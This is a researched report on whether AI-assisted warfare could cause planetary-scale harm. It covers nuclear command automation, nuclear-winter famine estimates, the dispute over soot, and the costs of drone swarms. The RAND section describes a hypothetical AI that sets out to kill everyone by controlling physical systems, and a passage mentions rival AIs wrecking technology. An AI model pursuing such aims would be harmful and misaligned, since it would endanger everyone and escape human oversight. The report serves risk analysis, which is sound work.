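# Could War Fought with AI Have Planetary-Scale Consequences?

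## What counts as a planetary-scale war

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to guide drones, sort intelligence and recommend courses of action. Several of the countries that use AI this way also have nuclear weapons. Researchers who study global catastrophes ask whether a war fought with AI could kill people across the world, or change the Earth in ways that outlast the fighting.

"Earth-altering battle" has no settled meaning among analysts. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a New Republic article on AI and the US nuclear arsenal, uses a similar phrase, "potentially world-altering consequences." Such phrases could describe a war that kills 100 million people without changing the climate, or one that kills far fewer in the fighting but then ruins harvests on several continents. "Planetary-scale consequences" is a more useful term. It means harm that reaches most of the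 world's people, or a lasting change in the climate, the food supply or another system the whole world depends on.

International law contains a related idea, though with a much lower bar. The 1976 ENMOD Convention forbids states to manipulate natural processes as a weapon against one another, for example by causing earthquakes or changing the weather, where the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres, about the area of a large city, and "long-lasting" as months, or about a season. The treaty covers only deliberate manipulation, so it fits nuclear winter badly, since soot from burning cities would cool the globe as a by-product of the strikes. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions comes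 closer. It bans methods of war that "may be expected" to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and all three conditions must hold at once. Neither test counts deaths, so neither helps much in comparing wars.

### Thresholds

The literature on catastrophic risk uses rough death tolls to classify disasters. Bostrom and Cirkovic gave an early and influential definition in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or does 10 trillion dollars of damage, even if some region of the world escapes it. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small. They deliberately left the definition vague between those points because they saw no need for an exact cut-off.

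The vagueness does no harm for many topics, such as an asteroid impact that kills hundreds of millions. It matters more for military AI, because some scenarios that people take seriously fall inside the gap, with projected deaths in the hundreds of thousands or the low millions. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) therefore chose a working threshold between the two points in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They define a global catastrophe as an event or a series of directly connected events that kills at least one million people, within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They accept that any such line is open to dispute, but theirs is more practical for studying war.

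The conditions on place and time matter as much as the number of deaths. A civil war that killed two million people inside one country would be horrific, but it would not be a global catastrophe. Deaths from a famine that followed a nuclear war could count towards the total if they came within a few years and one accepts that the war caused them directly.

Existential catastrophe is a different kind of threshold, which depends on whether humanity can recover. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons does not meet that definition. Bostrom called it "endurable", meaning only that humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom thought an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might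 have met the definition if its effects had lasted long enough. A smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, would not, although it could destroy the cities it hit.

Both world wars meet the thresholds based on deaths but not the existential one. *Why World War II Was History's Deadliest War* (Piesing, 2026) puts the toll of the First World War at roughly 20 million deaths and that of the Second at 60 to 80 million. The second range is wide because the war destroyed archives, borders and whole states, which made the dead hard to count. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's 1940 population, a share equal to around 250 million people today. It spread across Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific and involved people from more than 50 countries, so it arguably had planetary-scale consequences in the sense of harm to most of the world's people. Neither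 war had a lasting effect on the climate.

The Second World War reached that scale without AI, and almost without nuclear weapons. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 214,000 people, according to Maas and colleagues, well under 1 per cent of the war's dead. The rest of the killing took years and required enormous factories. The United States alone built about 300,000 aircraft, according to Piesing. Famine, disease, forced labour and displacement killed tens of millions of civilians. A single modern nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so a handful used on large cities could pass the one-million mark within a day.

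A death toll would not capture the scale of a few imagined wars. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, describes a "phantasmal war" in which two rival AIs wreck nearly all advanced technology but leave the people around it alive.

### Three military uses of AI

Much of what armies do with AI is routine, such as planning supplies, predicting when equipment will need repair, and training staff. The debate about catastrophe concerns a narrower set of uses.

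An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. Torpedoes that homed in on sound were used in the Second World War, and dozens of countries have warship guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without an order. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed systems able to engage targets with no operator involved. They also cite a 2021 United Nations report, which suggested that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya on its own. Claims like this are hard to check, because a drone that can act alone looks the same from outside when a person is steering it.

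A drone swarm consists of many drones that coordinate with one another, so a thousand drones flown separately by their own pilots are not a swarm, however much damage they do. A human may still choose what a swarm attacks, so a swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, though people often confuse the two.

Decision-support systems analyse data or recommend actions to a commander, who formally decides what to do. In War on the Rocks' interview *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp cite the Pentagon's use of AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran. The value of the human decision depends on how much time and attention the commander gives it. Garcia (2026), a professor at Northeastern University writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, expects that commanders under pressure may rely on a recommendation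 instead of waiting for a full analysis. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias, in which people trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own judgment.

The third use is in or near nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state orders and launches nuclear weapons or holds them back. Automation has a long history here too. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union deployed a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which operators could switch on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the country's arsenal semi-automatically, with a few people still involved in the process. Perimeter used an older kind of automation than today's machine learning, but it shows how far a nuclear power was once willing to automate a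 launch.

Present uses appear more modest. Scharre and Depp say that nuclear operations are a lower priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, though work continues on areas such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could improve how those systems process, verify and present information. AI may also run in an electricity grid or an intelligence database on which nuclear forces depend, and Maas and colleagues argue that problems there could affect nuclear decisions even if AI has no part in a launch order. In November 2024 China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves most of these other uses open.

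### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear-armed states try to deter attacks on themselves by threatening to retaliate so heavily that an attacker would lose more than it could gain. The threat works only if a state has a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country that kept all its missiles at a few known sites might lose every one of them in the first salvo, and its rivals would know it. Nuclear powers therefore hide part of their arsenals, often on submarines. While both sides have a second-strike capability and believe that the other has it, neither gains by striking first. If one side begins to doubt its own, it has a reason to fire in a crisis before it loses its weapons. The other side can foresee this, which gives it a reason to fire even sooner.

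This arrangement depends as much on what governments believe as on the weapons they have. Garcia lists a loss of confidence in the second strike among the dangers of bringing AI into nuclear command. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss whether future AI could make the oceans "transparent" and expose submarines. Even if the technology worked imperfectly, a government that suspected its submarines had become visible might put its forces on higher alert.

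### Likelihood and destructiveness

Specialists usually define risk as probability multiplied by magnitude, a formula that Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, applies to catastrophes of this size. For a great war it can take this form:

expected deaths per year = P × D

Here P is the chance that such a war begins in a given year, and D is the average number of people it would kill if it did. With invented figures of 1 per cent for P and 100 million for D, expected deaths are one million a year. If AI doubled either P or D, expected deaths would rise to two million a year.

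The two cases have little else in common. AI might raise P if a faulty warning system led a government to believe it was under attack, though every death in the war that followed would come from missiles that already exist. It might raise D through cheap autonomous weapons that kill more people in a war that would have happened anyway. Evidence for one case is not evidence for the other, and a measure that helps against one, such as giving leaders more time to check a warning, may do nothing about the other.

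Writers on the subject often confuse how likely AI weapons make a catastrophic war with how many people the weapons themselves could kill. The charity adviser Founders Pledge calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" that could open the way to wars with millions or even billions of deaths. Its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* mostly argues that these weapons make such wars more likely, through faster decisions, automation bias, and complex systems that are prone to accidents. The billions of deaths would come from the thermonuclear war that might follow.

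Escalation belongs under likelihood, even though it also makes a conflict more destructive. If automated systems turn a border clash into a nuclear exchange, the risk in question is that of the nuclear war, and the clash is only how it began. The same applies to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows beyond what either side's leaders intended, and to its fastest form, the "flash war", which interacting automated systems start or widen before people can intervene.

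AI could also push P and D in opposite directions. Garcia reports that supporters of military AI expect more accurate targeting and fewer casualties, but warns that AI may lower the threshold for starting a conflict. If both are right, wars would be less deadly on average but more frequent, and the overall risk would depend on how many of the additional wars grew into great wars.

One limit of the formula is that it treats a catastrophe that kills everyone as a larger version of one that kills half, even though extinction would leave nobody to recover or learn from it. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that how much worse this makes extinction depends on the weight one gives to people who might otherwise have lived in the future.

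### Why all the evidence is indirect

No great powers have yet fought each other with AI-assisted forces, and no two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. Researchers therefore can't estimate the danger from past cases, as they can for some other catastrophes. Astronomers can work out from craters how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and students of pandemics can extrapolate from past outbreaks. Scholars of nuclear war have to understand "an event that never happened", in a phrase that Maas and colleagues quote. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that analysts of such risks have to rely largely on plausible argument, analogy and subjective judgment, but they thought it a mistake to ignore a risk for that reason.

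No planetary-scale war has been fought with AI, so researchers have studied the possibility indirectly. Climate scientists use physical models to calculate the effects of soot from burning cities, given an assumed number of weapons and their targets. Cost estimates suggest how many armed drones a state could afford, but not how many people the drones would kill. Theories of escalation describe the steps by which a war could grow, as do more extreme scenarios about superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including strategy and weapons research. These theories and scenarios may show that a war could grow in a particular way, but not how likely that is.

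Other evidence comes from accidents and false alarms in automated systems and from the use of AI in current wars, though none of these cases has escalated to a great war. Players in war games make decisions under some pressure, but with nothing real at stake. Researchers also put language models, the kind of AI that produces text, through simulated crises, although a model's choices may be a poor guide to a government's. Experts and professional forecasters use all this evidence to assign probabilities to the outcome, but they have no past case to check those probabilities against.

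## How much damage a war could do to the planet

The best-studied way a war could change the whole Earth begins with nuclear weapons setting cities on fire. Most of the evidence therefore comes from climate scientists, and very little concerns AI. This evidence is relevant to D, the number of people a great war would kill, and it describes wars that could be fought with existing arsenals.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

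A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across many square kilometres at once, partly through its heat and partly because the blast wrecks buildings and exposes their contents. Where there is plenty to burn and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from every side and sends up a tall column of hot smoke. The smoke carries soot, also called black carbon.

The harm from soot depends on how high it rises. Rain clears it from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, which begins at roughly 12 kilometres. Soot that gets there absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and climbs further, while winds carry it round the world. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes simulations from 2007 in which the soot took about seven years to shrink to a little over a third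 of its original amount. In a newer model, the soot clears faster, but the first few years are even colder.

With less sunlight reaching the ground, land cools within weeks and the oceans cool more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls, and the summer monsoons weaken. Crops ripen too late or die of cold. Once stored food runs out, famine can reach countries that no weapon hit, especially those that imported much of their food from countries that have stopped selling it.

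The term "nuclear winter" dates from 1983. Strictly, it refers to the worst case, in which much of the Northern Hemisphere stays below freezing even in summer. A smaller war might cool the planet by a degree or two, too little to count as a nuclear winter but possibly enough to ruin harvests.

Scientists have observed parts of this chain of events. Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it further and it lasted for months. But those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest war in most of the models produces about 250 times as much. Researchers discussed another comparison, with volcanoes, at the *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), held by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that campaigns against nuclear weapons. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, crops failed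 as far away as New England, and farmers there sold livestock they could no longer feed.

Hot soot also destroys ozone, the gas that shields the surface from ultraviolet light. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimated that a war between India and Pakistan that produced five million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra skin-cancer deaths over the following century. They estimated that a US-Russian war with 30 times as much soot would reduce skin-cancer deaths, because the soot would block so much of the light at first. Both effects would be small compared with the famine. The extra ultraviolet light might matter more through its effects on crops and animals, which nobody has yet quantified.

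### Estimates of the famine

In 2022, Xia and colleagues published the first estimate of food lost from both land and sea across a range of nuclear wars, in the journal Nature Food. They used a climate model to simulate the effects of six different amounts of soot. They fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into a model of four staple crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and a model of ocean fisheries, then calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year after the war, once it had used up its stores.

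| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Starved by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
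| US and allies–Russia | 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

(Three of the wars use the same number of weapons but differ in the power of each one.)

In every row, the famine kills between 9 and 18 times as many people as the explosions. Even the smallest war cuts calories from the four crops by 7 per cent for five years, a bigger drop than any since global records began in 1961. In the largest war, those calories fall by about 90 per cent and farmland cools by up to 15 °C. Fish would help little, since wild-caught sea fish supply only about half a per cent of the world's calories.

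The losses are uneven and often fall far from the fighting. In the war between India and Pakistan that produces 27 million tonnes of soot, Russia loses 83 per cent of its food calories if farmers go on feeding livestock as before, while India loses 2 per cent. The calculation covers only the effects of the soot, so it leaves out India's ruined cities and poisoned soil. Australia and New Zealand fare best even in the US-Russian war because they would stay warm enough to grow wheat, although they would probably also receive many refugees.

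These death tolls depend as much on assumptions about how people would respond as on the physics. Xia and co-authors assumed that all international trade in food would stop, and that each country would feed as many people as it could while the rest starved. They also calculated what would happen if the world shared its food equally, wasted none of it at home and ate the grain now fed to animals. Everyone could then be fed even after a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot, which would otherwise starve 2.5 billion people. Governments are unlikely to cooperate this well after a nuclear war, but the difference between the two results shows how much of the famine would depend on decisions made after the fighting.

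The model's other omissions could make its estimate too high or too low. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, and factories might make food that needs no sunlight, which would reduce the harm. The model also leaves out fuel and fertiliser shortages and radioactive contamination, which would increase it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, warns in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring down power, water and financial systems well beyond the blast zones.

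### The dispute over soot

Once the soot is in the stratosphere, climate models broadly agree that the Earth cools. The argument is over how much soot would get there, which depends on several quantities multiplied together:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel burned per square metre × share of that fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that rises high enough

The four factors are multiplied together, so an error in any one changes the result by the same proportion. If each were half what a modeller assumed, the total would be a sixteenth of the estimate. Most global climate studies skip this calculation and start from a fixed amount of smoke at a chosen height, according to *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020).

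Scientists at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated the smallest India–Pakistan war scenario, with 100 weapons, in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018). They modelled the fireball, the fire and the rising smoke, and then the effect on the climate. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far short of the five million usually assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. The cooling was slight, mostly confined to the far north, and no longer detectable after five years.

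They also ran their climate model with all five million tonnes of soot placed between 9 and 13 kilometres up, and got roughly the cooling that earlier researchers had found. So in this case the two sides disagreed mainly about how high the soot would rise, and little about how much there would be or how the climate would respond to it at that height.

Alan Robock of Rutgers University and other nuclear winter researchers objected to the simulation. They argued that the district it modelled, a country-club area of Atlanta, had too little fuel to represent a dense South Asian city, and that the wind was too strong for a firestorm. In their view, the simulation also ended too soon and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which would push smoke higher.

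The Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). They ran further simulations with more fuel, and pointed out that the wind near the ground had been gentle enough for a firestorm. They defended the short simulation by arguing that most soot that can reach the upper atmosphere does so early. They agreed that condensation needed more research. They conceded that their fire had never become a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete. Critics reply that the contents of concrete buildings also burn.

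The concession about the firestorm seems to me the important one, since a firestorm is what would carry the soot up. 

The 2018 result describes a city that burns without one, and it leaves open whether a real attack would produce one.

In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), researchers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, modelled the same 100-weapon war and showed that the climate effect depends heavily on how much fuel burns. With 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, the soot washed out quickly and the global climate did not change. With 160 kilograms, and 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. Researchers could measure where the cities of India and Pakistan fall between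 those two fuel figures, but Robock and colleagues still list this as an open question.

The dispute is also political. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university scientists have mostly found severe effects while the weapons laboratories have mostly played them down, and argues that the laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that severe effects would undermine. On the university side, Robock and colleagues openly call for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Neither fact settles how high soot rises. The Livermore result is useful partly because it includes findings that are unwelcome to each side.

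### The National Academies and the UN panel

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), an independent review that the US Congress requested in 2021, covers the whole chain from explosions to social collapse, except for radioactive fallout, which was outside its task. It includes no modeling of its own and doesn't estimate the death toll of any war.

The committee proposed modelling four wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It thought a country would more plausibly use about half its arsenal than all of it, and criticised earlier studies for assuming exchanges far larger than today's stockpiles allow. By that standard, the US-Russian war in the famine model, with 4,400 weapons on cities, looks extreme, though not impossible. Fewer weapons could still produce a lot of soot if they hit the most combustible places.

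The committee did not take sides on the central question. According to Ross's summary, researchers agree that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the world substantially, but disagree on whether that much would get there. The committee found the most uncertainty in how cities burn and what they give off, and in how ecosystems and people would respond. Uncertainty accumulates because each step depends on the one before, so estimates of deaths from famine are much less certain than estimates of cooling from a known amount of soot. Some effects could outlast the soot. The oceans might stay cooler for decades, and spreading ice could prolong the cold by reflecting sunlight.

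Its main recommendation was that several research groups should run their models on the same wars and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. Researchers are starting to use a wider range of models. A University of Exeter team used a British climate model to simulate a small nuclear war on the Ukraine–Russia border. The university's *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* reports that, in the simulation, the war caused years of severe disruption and spread fallout across much of the world.

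The United Nations is conducting a broader study, and last carried out a comparable one in 1988. In December 2024, the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel, which has 21 members. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says the panel will study the physical and social effects of nuclear war from the local to the planetary scale. Unlike the American committee, the panel will cover radiation. It first met in September 2025, and its final report is due in 2027. NTI describes its budget as extremely tight.

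Brian Toon, who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, wrote in the announcement of an October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war run "from none to Earth's population". He considers deaths from the explosions relatively easy to calculate, at perhaps hundreds of millions. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could, he says, kill ten times as many, but are much harder to predict.

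### Damage without nuclear winter

Other proposed routes to global damage have had far less study, and for most of them there is nothing like the famine model.

**Engineered pathogens** could reach the furthest. A disease spreads by itself, so the harm does not depend on how much an attacker releases, and no border reliably stops it. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, probably more than the First World War, and nobody had designed it. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic research on the subject, 

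counts engineered biology among the new threats to civilisation. The review treats human extinction as something that may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule out. As a weapon of war, a contagious disease has the obvious drawback that it would also kill the attacker's own people, unless the attacker had a vaccine or did not care.

**Orbital debris** would do global damage by destroying satellites. Each destroyed satellite leaves thousands of fragments that move fast enough to destroy others, and enough collisions could set off a chain reaction that makes some orbits unusable. Air resistance clears the lowest orbits within a few years, but higher up the fragments can stay for centuries. The world would lose many of the satellites it uses for weather forecasts, communications and images of the ground. Navigation satellites fly much higher and might survive. People would die mainly through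 indirect effects, such as missed storm warnings, and no plausible account of debris alone has a death toll near that of a nuclear famine.

**Loss of power grids** is a more direct danger to life, because water pumps, hospitals, refrigeration and fuel supplies all need electricity. Attackers could disable a grid with software, or with missiles or drone swarms aimed at substations. In August 2003 an accidental blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and most had power again within two days. A deliberate attack that destroyed large transformers could cause a far longer blackout, since manufacturers can take more than a year to replace them. The physical damage would stop at the edge of the grid, which at most covers a large part of a continent. The harm would become global only if attacks hit many grids at once, or if the effects spread through trade and finance,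 as NTI fears.

**Attacks on geoengineering** would require a programme that does not yet exist. Governments might one day spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to offset global warming. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them while greenhouse gases continued to build up. If a war stopped the flights, most of the warming they had offset would return within a decade or two, much faster than crops or wildlife could adjust. This rapid warming, known as termination shock, would affect the whole planet, and its severity would depend on how much warming the programme had been offsetting. An attacker would have to keep the flights from resuming for months, because another country could otherwise restart them before the particles disappeared.

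### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work on national security, examined whether AI could kill everyone. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes their three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering, meaning a deliberate attempt to wreck the climate. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one. They considered what each scenario would require but did not try to estimate its probability.

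Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team judged nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction, even with a nuclear winter, because people are too numerous, scattered and adaptable. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the team saw pandemics as a bigger threat. But a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. To cause extinction, the AI would have to reach those survivors too, including people in remote places.

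However, the team could not rule out extinction through pathogens or through the mass production of gases that trap heat far more strongly than carbon dioxide. Either would take a long, deliberate effort. An AI would have to aim to kill everyone, control important physical systems, and either get help from people or manage without them. The last requirement could become easier to meet if robots become more capable.

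RAND's conclusion about nuclear war offers limited reassurance. A war that starved five billion people would be by far the worst event in human history, but it would not count as extinction under RAND's test because more than a billion people would survive. The study also includes little about whether the survivors could rebuild, which matters for the wider definition of existential catastrophe.

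### Whether AI adds to the damage

AI would mostly affect the chance of nuclear war rather than the damage it does, since soot from a burning city behaves the same way whether or not AI recommended the strike. AI might make an exchange harder to stop after the first 100 weapons, which in the famine model could mean billions of deaths instead of hundreds of millions, but this report counts escalation under likelihood. AI could also reduce the damage if better targeting led commanders to spare cities.

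Pathogens are the clearest case where AI could add to the damage itself. If AI helped someone make a disease deadlier or more contagious than any they could make without it, each attack would kill more people. Attacks might also become more likely because they would require less skill.

AI could affect both the likelihood of an attack on power grids and the damage it does. Finding software weaknesses faster might let an attacker shut down many grids at once, turning a regional disaster into a wider one, although the same tools would help defenders fix those weaknesses. For orbital debris, AI would mainly change the odds that a conflict in space begins or spreads, because the fragments follow the same paths whether or not AI is involved.

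An attack on a geoengineering programme would release only the warming that the programme had been masking, so here too AI would mainly affect the likelihood of the damage. In RAND's malicious scenario, by contrast, an AI would organise the production of heat-trapping gases on a huge scale. That would cause damage that no existing weapon can, but the AI would need factories, raw materials and years in which nobody stopped it.

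## Whether drone swarms alone could kill millions

AI might also make a war deadlier through cheap autonomous drones, even without nuclear weapons or disease. People who want to ban these drones often call them weapons of mass destruction. The best-known statement of this view is "Slaughterbots", a short film released in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. In the film, tiny drones identify people by their faces and kill them. Their fictional manufacturer claims that $25 million worth of drones could wipe out half a city, according to an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* (2021) describes a sequel, released that year, in which drones and armed robots kill protesters, help bank robbers and assassinate scientists.

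The argument behind the films is that with drones that pick their own targets, killing more people would no longer take more soldiers, who have to be recruited, fed and persuaded. One person could launch a thousand or a million drones, and the only limit would be how many that person could buy. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who created the first film, told Breaking Defense (2019) that full autonomy "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

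Kallenborn (2020) compared drone swarms with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* and concluded that some swarms qualify as weapons of mass destruction. Armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves could pass any threshold for mass casualties if they were large enough, and they can't yet reliably tell soldiers from civilians. But they kill with bullets and explosives, and Kallenborn rates them as less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. Elsewhere, in a passage quoted by Maas and colleagues, Kallenborn judges that swarms could match the destruction of Hiroshima or Nagasaki but not that of most large nuclear weapons.

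Even if this is right, it would take about seven attacks as deadly as Hiroshima to kill a million people. The label also covers weapons that have never come near that number. Chemical weapons clearly qualify, yet by Kallenborn's figures they killed about 90,000 people in the First World War.

A month after the first film, the defence analyst Paul Scharre published a rebuttal, CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), in which he called the film "very much science fiction". He argued that its plot depends on four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence will exist, that governments will be unable to keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists will be able to launch large, coordinated attacks. Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to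 fanciful. He also pointed out that terrorists could already get the underlying technology, which makes it harder to see what a ban would achieve.

Russell and three colleagues, including the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, replied in 2018 that states do have reasons to build large drone forces, that defending against small drones is hard, and that terrorists could obtain them in quantity. Russell had already argued for the value of a ban in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder 2017). Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, he said, but nobody mass-produces the weapons because a treaty bans them. This seems the better argument about deaths in the millions, since a terrorist in a workshop might build dozens of drones but only an industry could build millions. Maas and colleagues also doubt that any terrorist group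 could scale up to a global attack, or prepare one unnoticed. Forecasts about drone terrorism tend to concern far fewer deaths, such as whether more than 50 people will die.

### The cost of a million deaths

Aguirre put numbers on the claim that drones are cheap. He assumed that a mass-produced drone would cost 100 dollars and that half of the drones would kill someone, so each death would take two drones, or 200 dollars. He then doubled this to allow for delivery:

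cost per death = (100 dollars ÷ 0.5) × 2 = 400 dollars

An attack that killed 100,000 people would therefore cost $40 million. One that killed a million would cost $400 million and use two million drones.

The war in Ukraine has since produced real cost figures, though the people who publish them have an interest in looking efficient. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* compares Aguirre's estimate with what Ukraine appears to spend on killing a Russian soldier. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, gave a slightly lower figure for his own units, according to Слово и дело's *Командующий СБС раскрыл стоимость ликвидации одного российского оккупанта* (2026). The defence ministry's average is much higher. Dnes.bg's *$3032 за руски войник срещу $1487 за инфраструктура*, in Bulgarian, reports it alongside an older estimate.

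| Estimate | Cost per death | Cost of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's assumptions | $400 | $400 million |
| Brovdi's units, 2026 | $918 | $918 million |
| Founders Pledge on Ukraine | about $1,000 | about $1 billion |
| Ukrainian defence ministry, June 2026 | more than $3,032 | more than $3 billion |
| Ukrainian forces, 2024 | about $20,000 | about $20 billion |

(The ministry's $3,032 is for each soldier killed or wounded, so a death alone would cost more.)

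A large state could afford any of these sums. President Zelensky said that Russia plans to spend 12 billion dollars next year on jet-powered drones and on loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). He said the figure came from internal Russian documents that Ukrainian intelligence had obtained. Twelve billion dollars is 12 times the cost of a million deaths at 1,000 dollars each.

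But I would be wary of using the table to estimate what a drone attack would cost. The Ukrainian figures come from a war in which soldiers on both sides are already within reach of each other's drones, and the figures seem to cover little beyond the weapons. "For one pilot to make a kill, a whole machine must work behind him," Brovdi said in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them* (2026). That machine includes surveillance and electronic warfare, which also cost money.

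A much larger sum comes from Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, who asked what it would take to target everyone on Earth. He rounded the world's population up to ten billion and allowed one drone per person at 30 dollars, the price of the cheapest camera drones he could find for sale:

10 billion people × 30 dollars = 300 billion dollars

This estimate assumes that no drone misses, nobody has a defence and delivery is free. Turchin still thought the total was too high for a superpower, which he believed would spend at most about 100 billion dollars on such a weapon. At Aguirre's figure of 400 dollars per death, the total would be 4 trillion dollars.

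### Drone production since 2023

Maas and colleagues concluded in 2023 that swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, partly because the world didn't make enough drones. They cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that buyers around the world would acquire about 2,000 attack drones and more than 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. The civilian market was far bigger, at around five million drones in 2020. They accepted that an attack on that scale might become possible if the whole commercial supply chain switched to weapons.

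The forecast turned out to be far too low. Zadorozhnyy (2025), in *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*, reports that the Ukrainian army expected to receive three million in 2025, nearly two and a half times as many as the year before. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small drone that its pilot steers through an onboard camera. Three million is 1,500 times what Janes expected the whole world to buy in a decade, although Janes was probably counting larger and more expensive aircraft.

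Estimates for 2026 are higher still, but they disagree. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to make more than seven million drones of all kinds (Online.ua, *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026*, 2026). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, puts FPV drones alone at eight or nine million (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). Independent analysts expect only five or six million aerial and naval drones, up from about four million in 2025 (TechRadar, *More than any other country in the world*, 2026). In October the ministry said its purchasing agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026), which favours the higher estimates.

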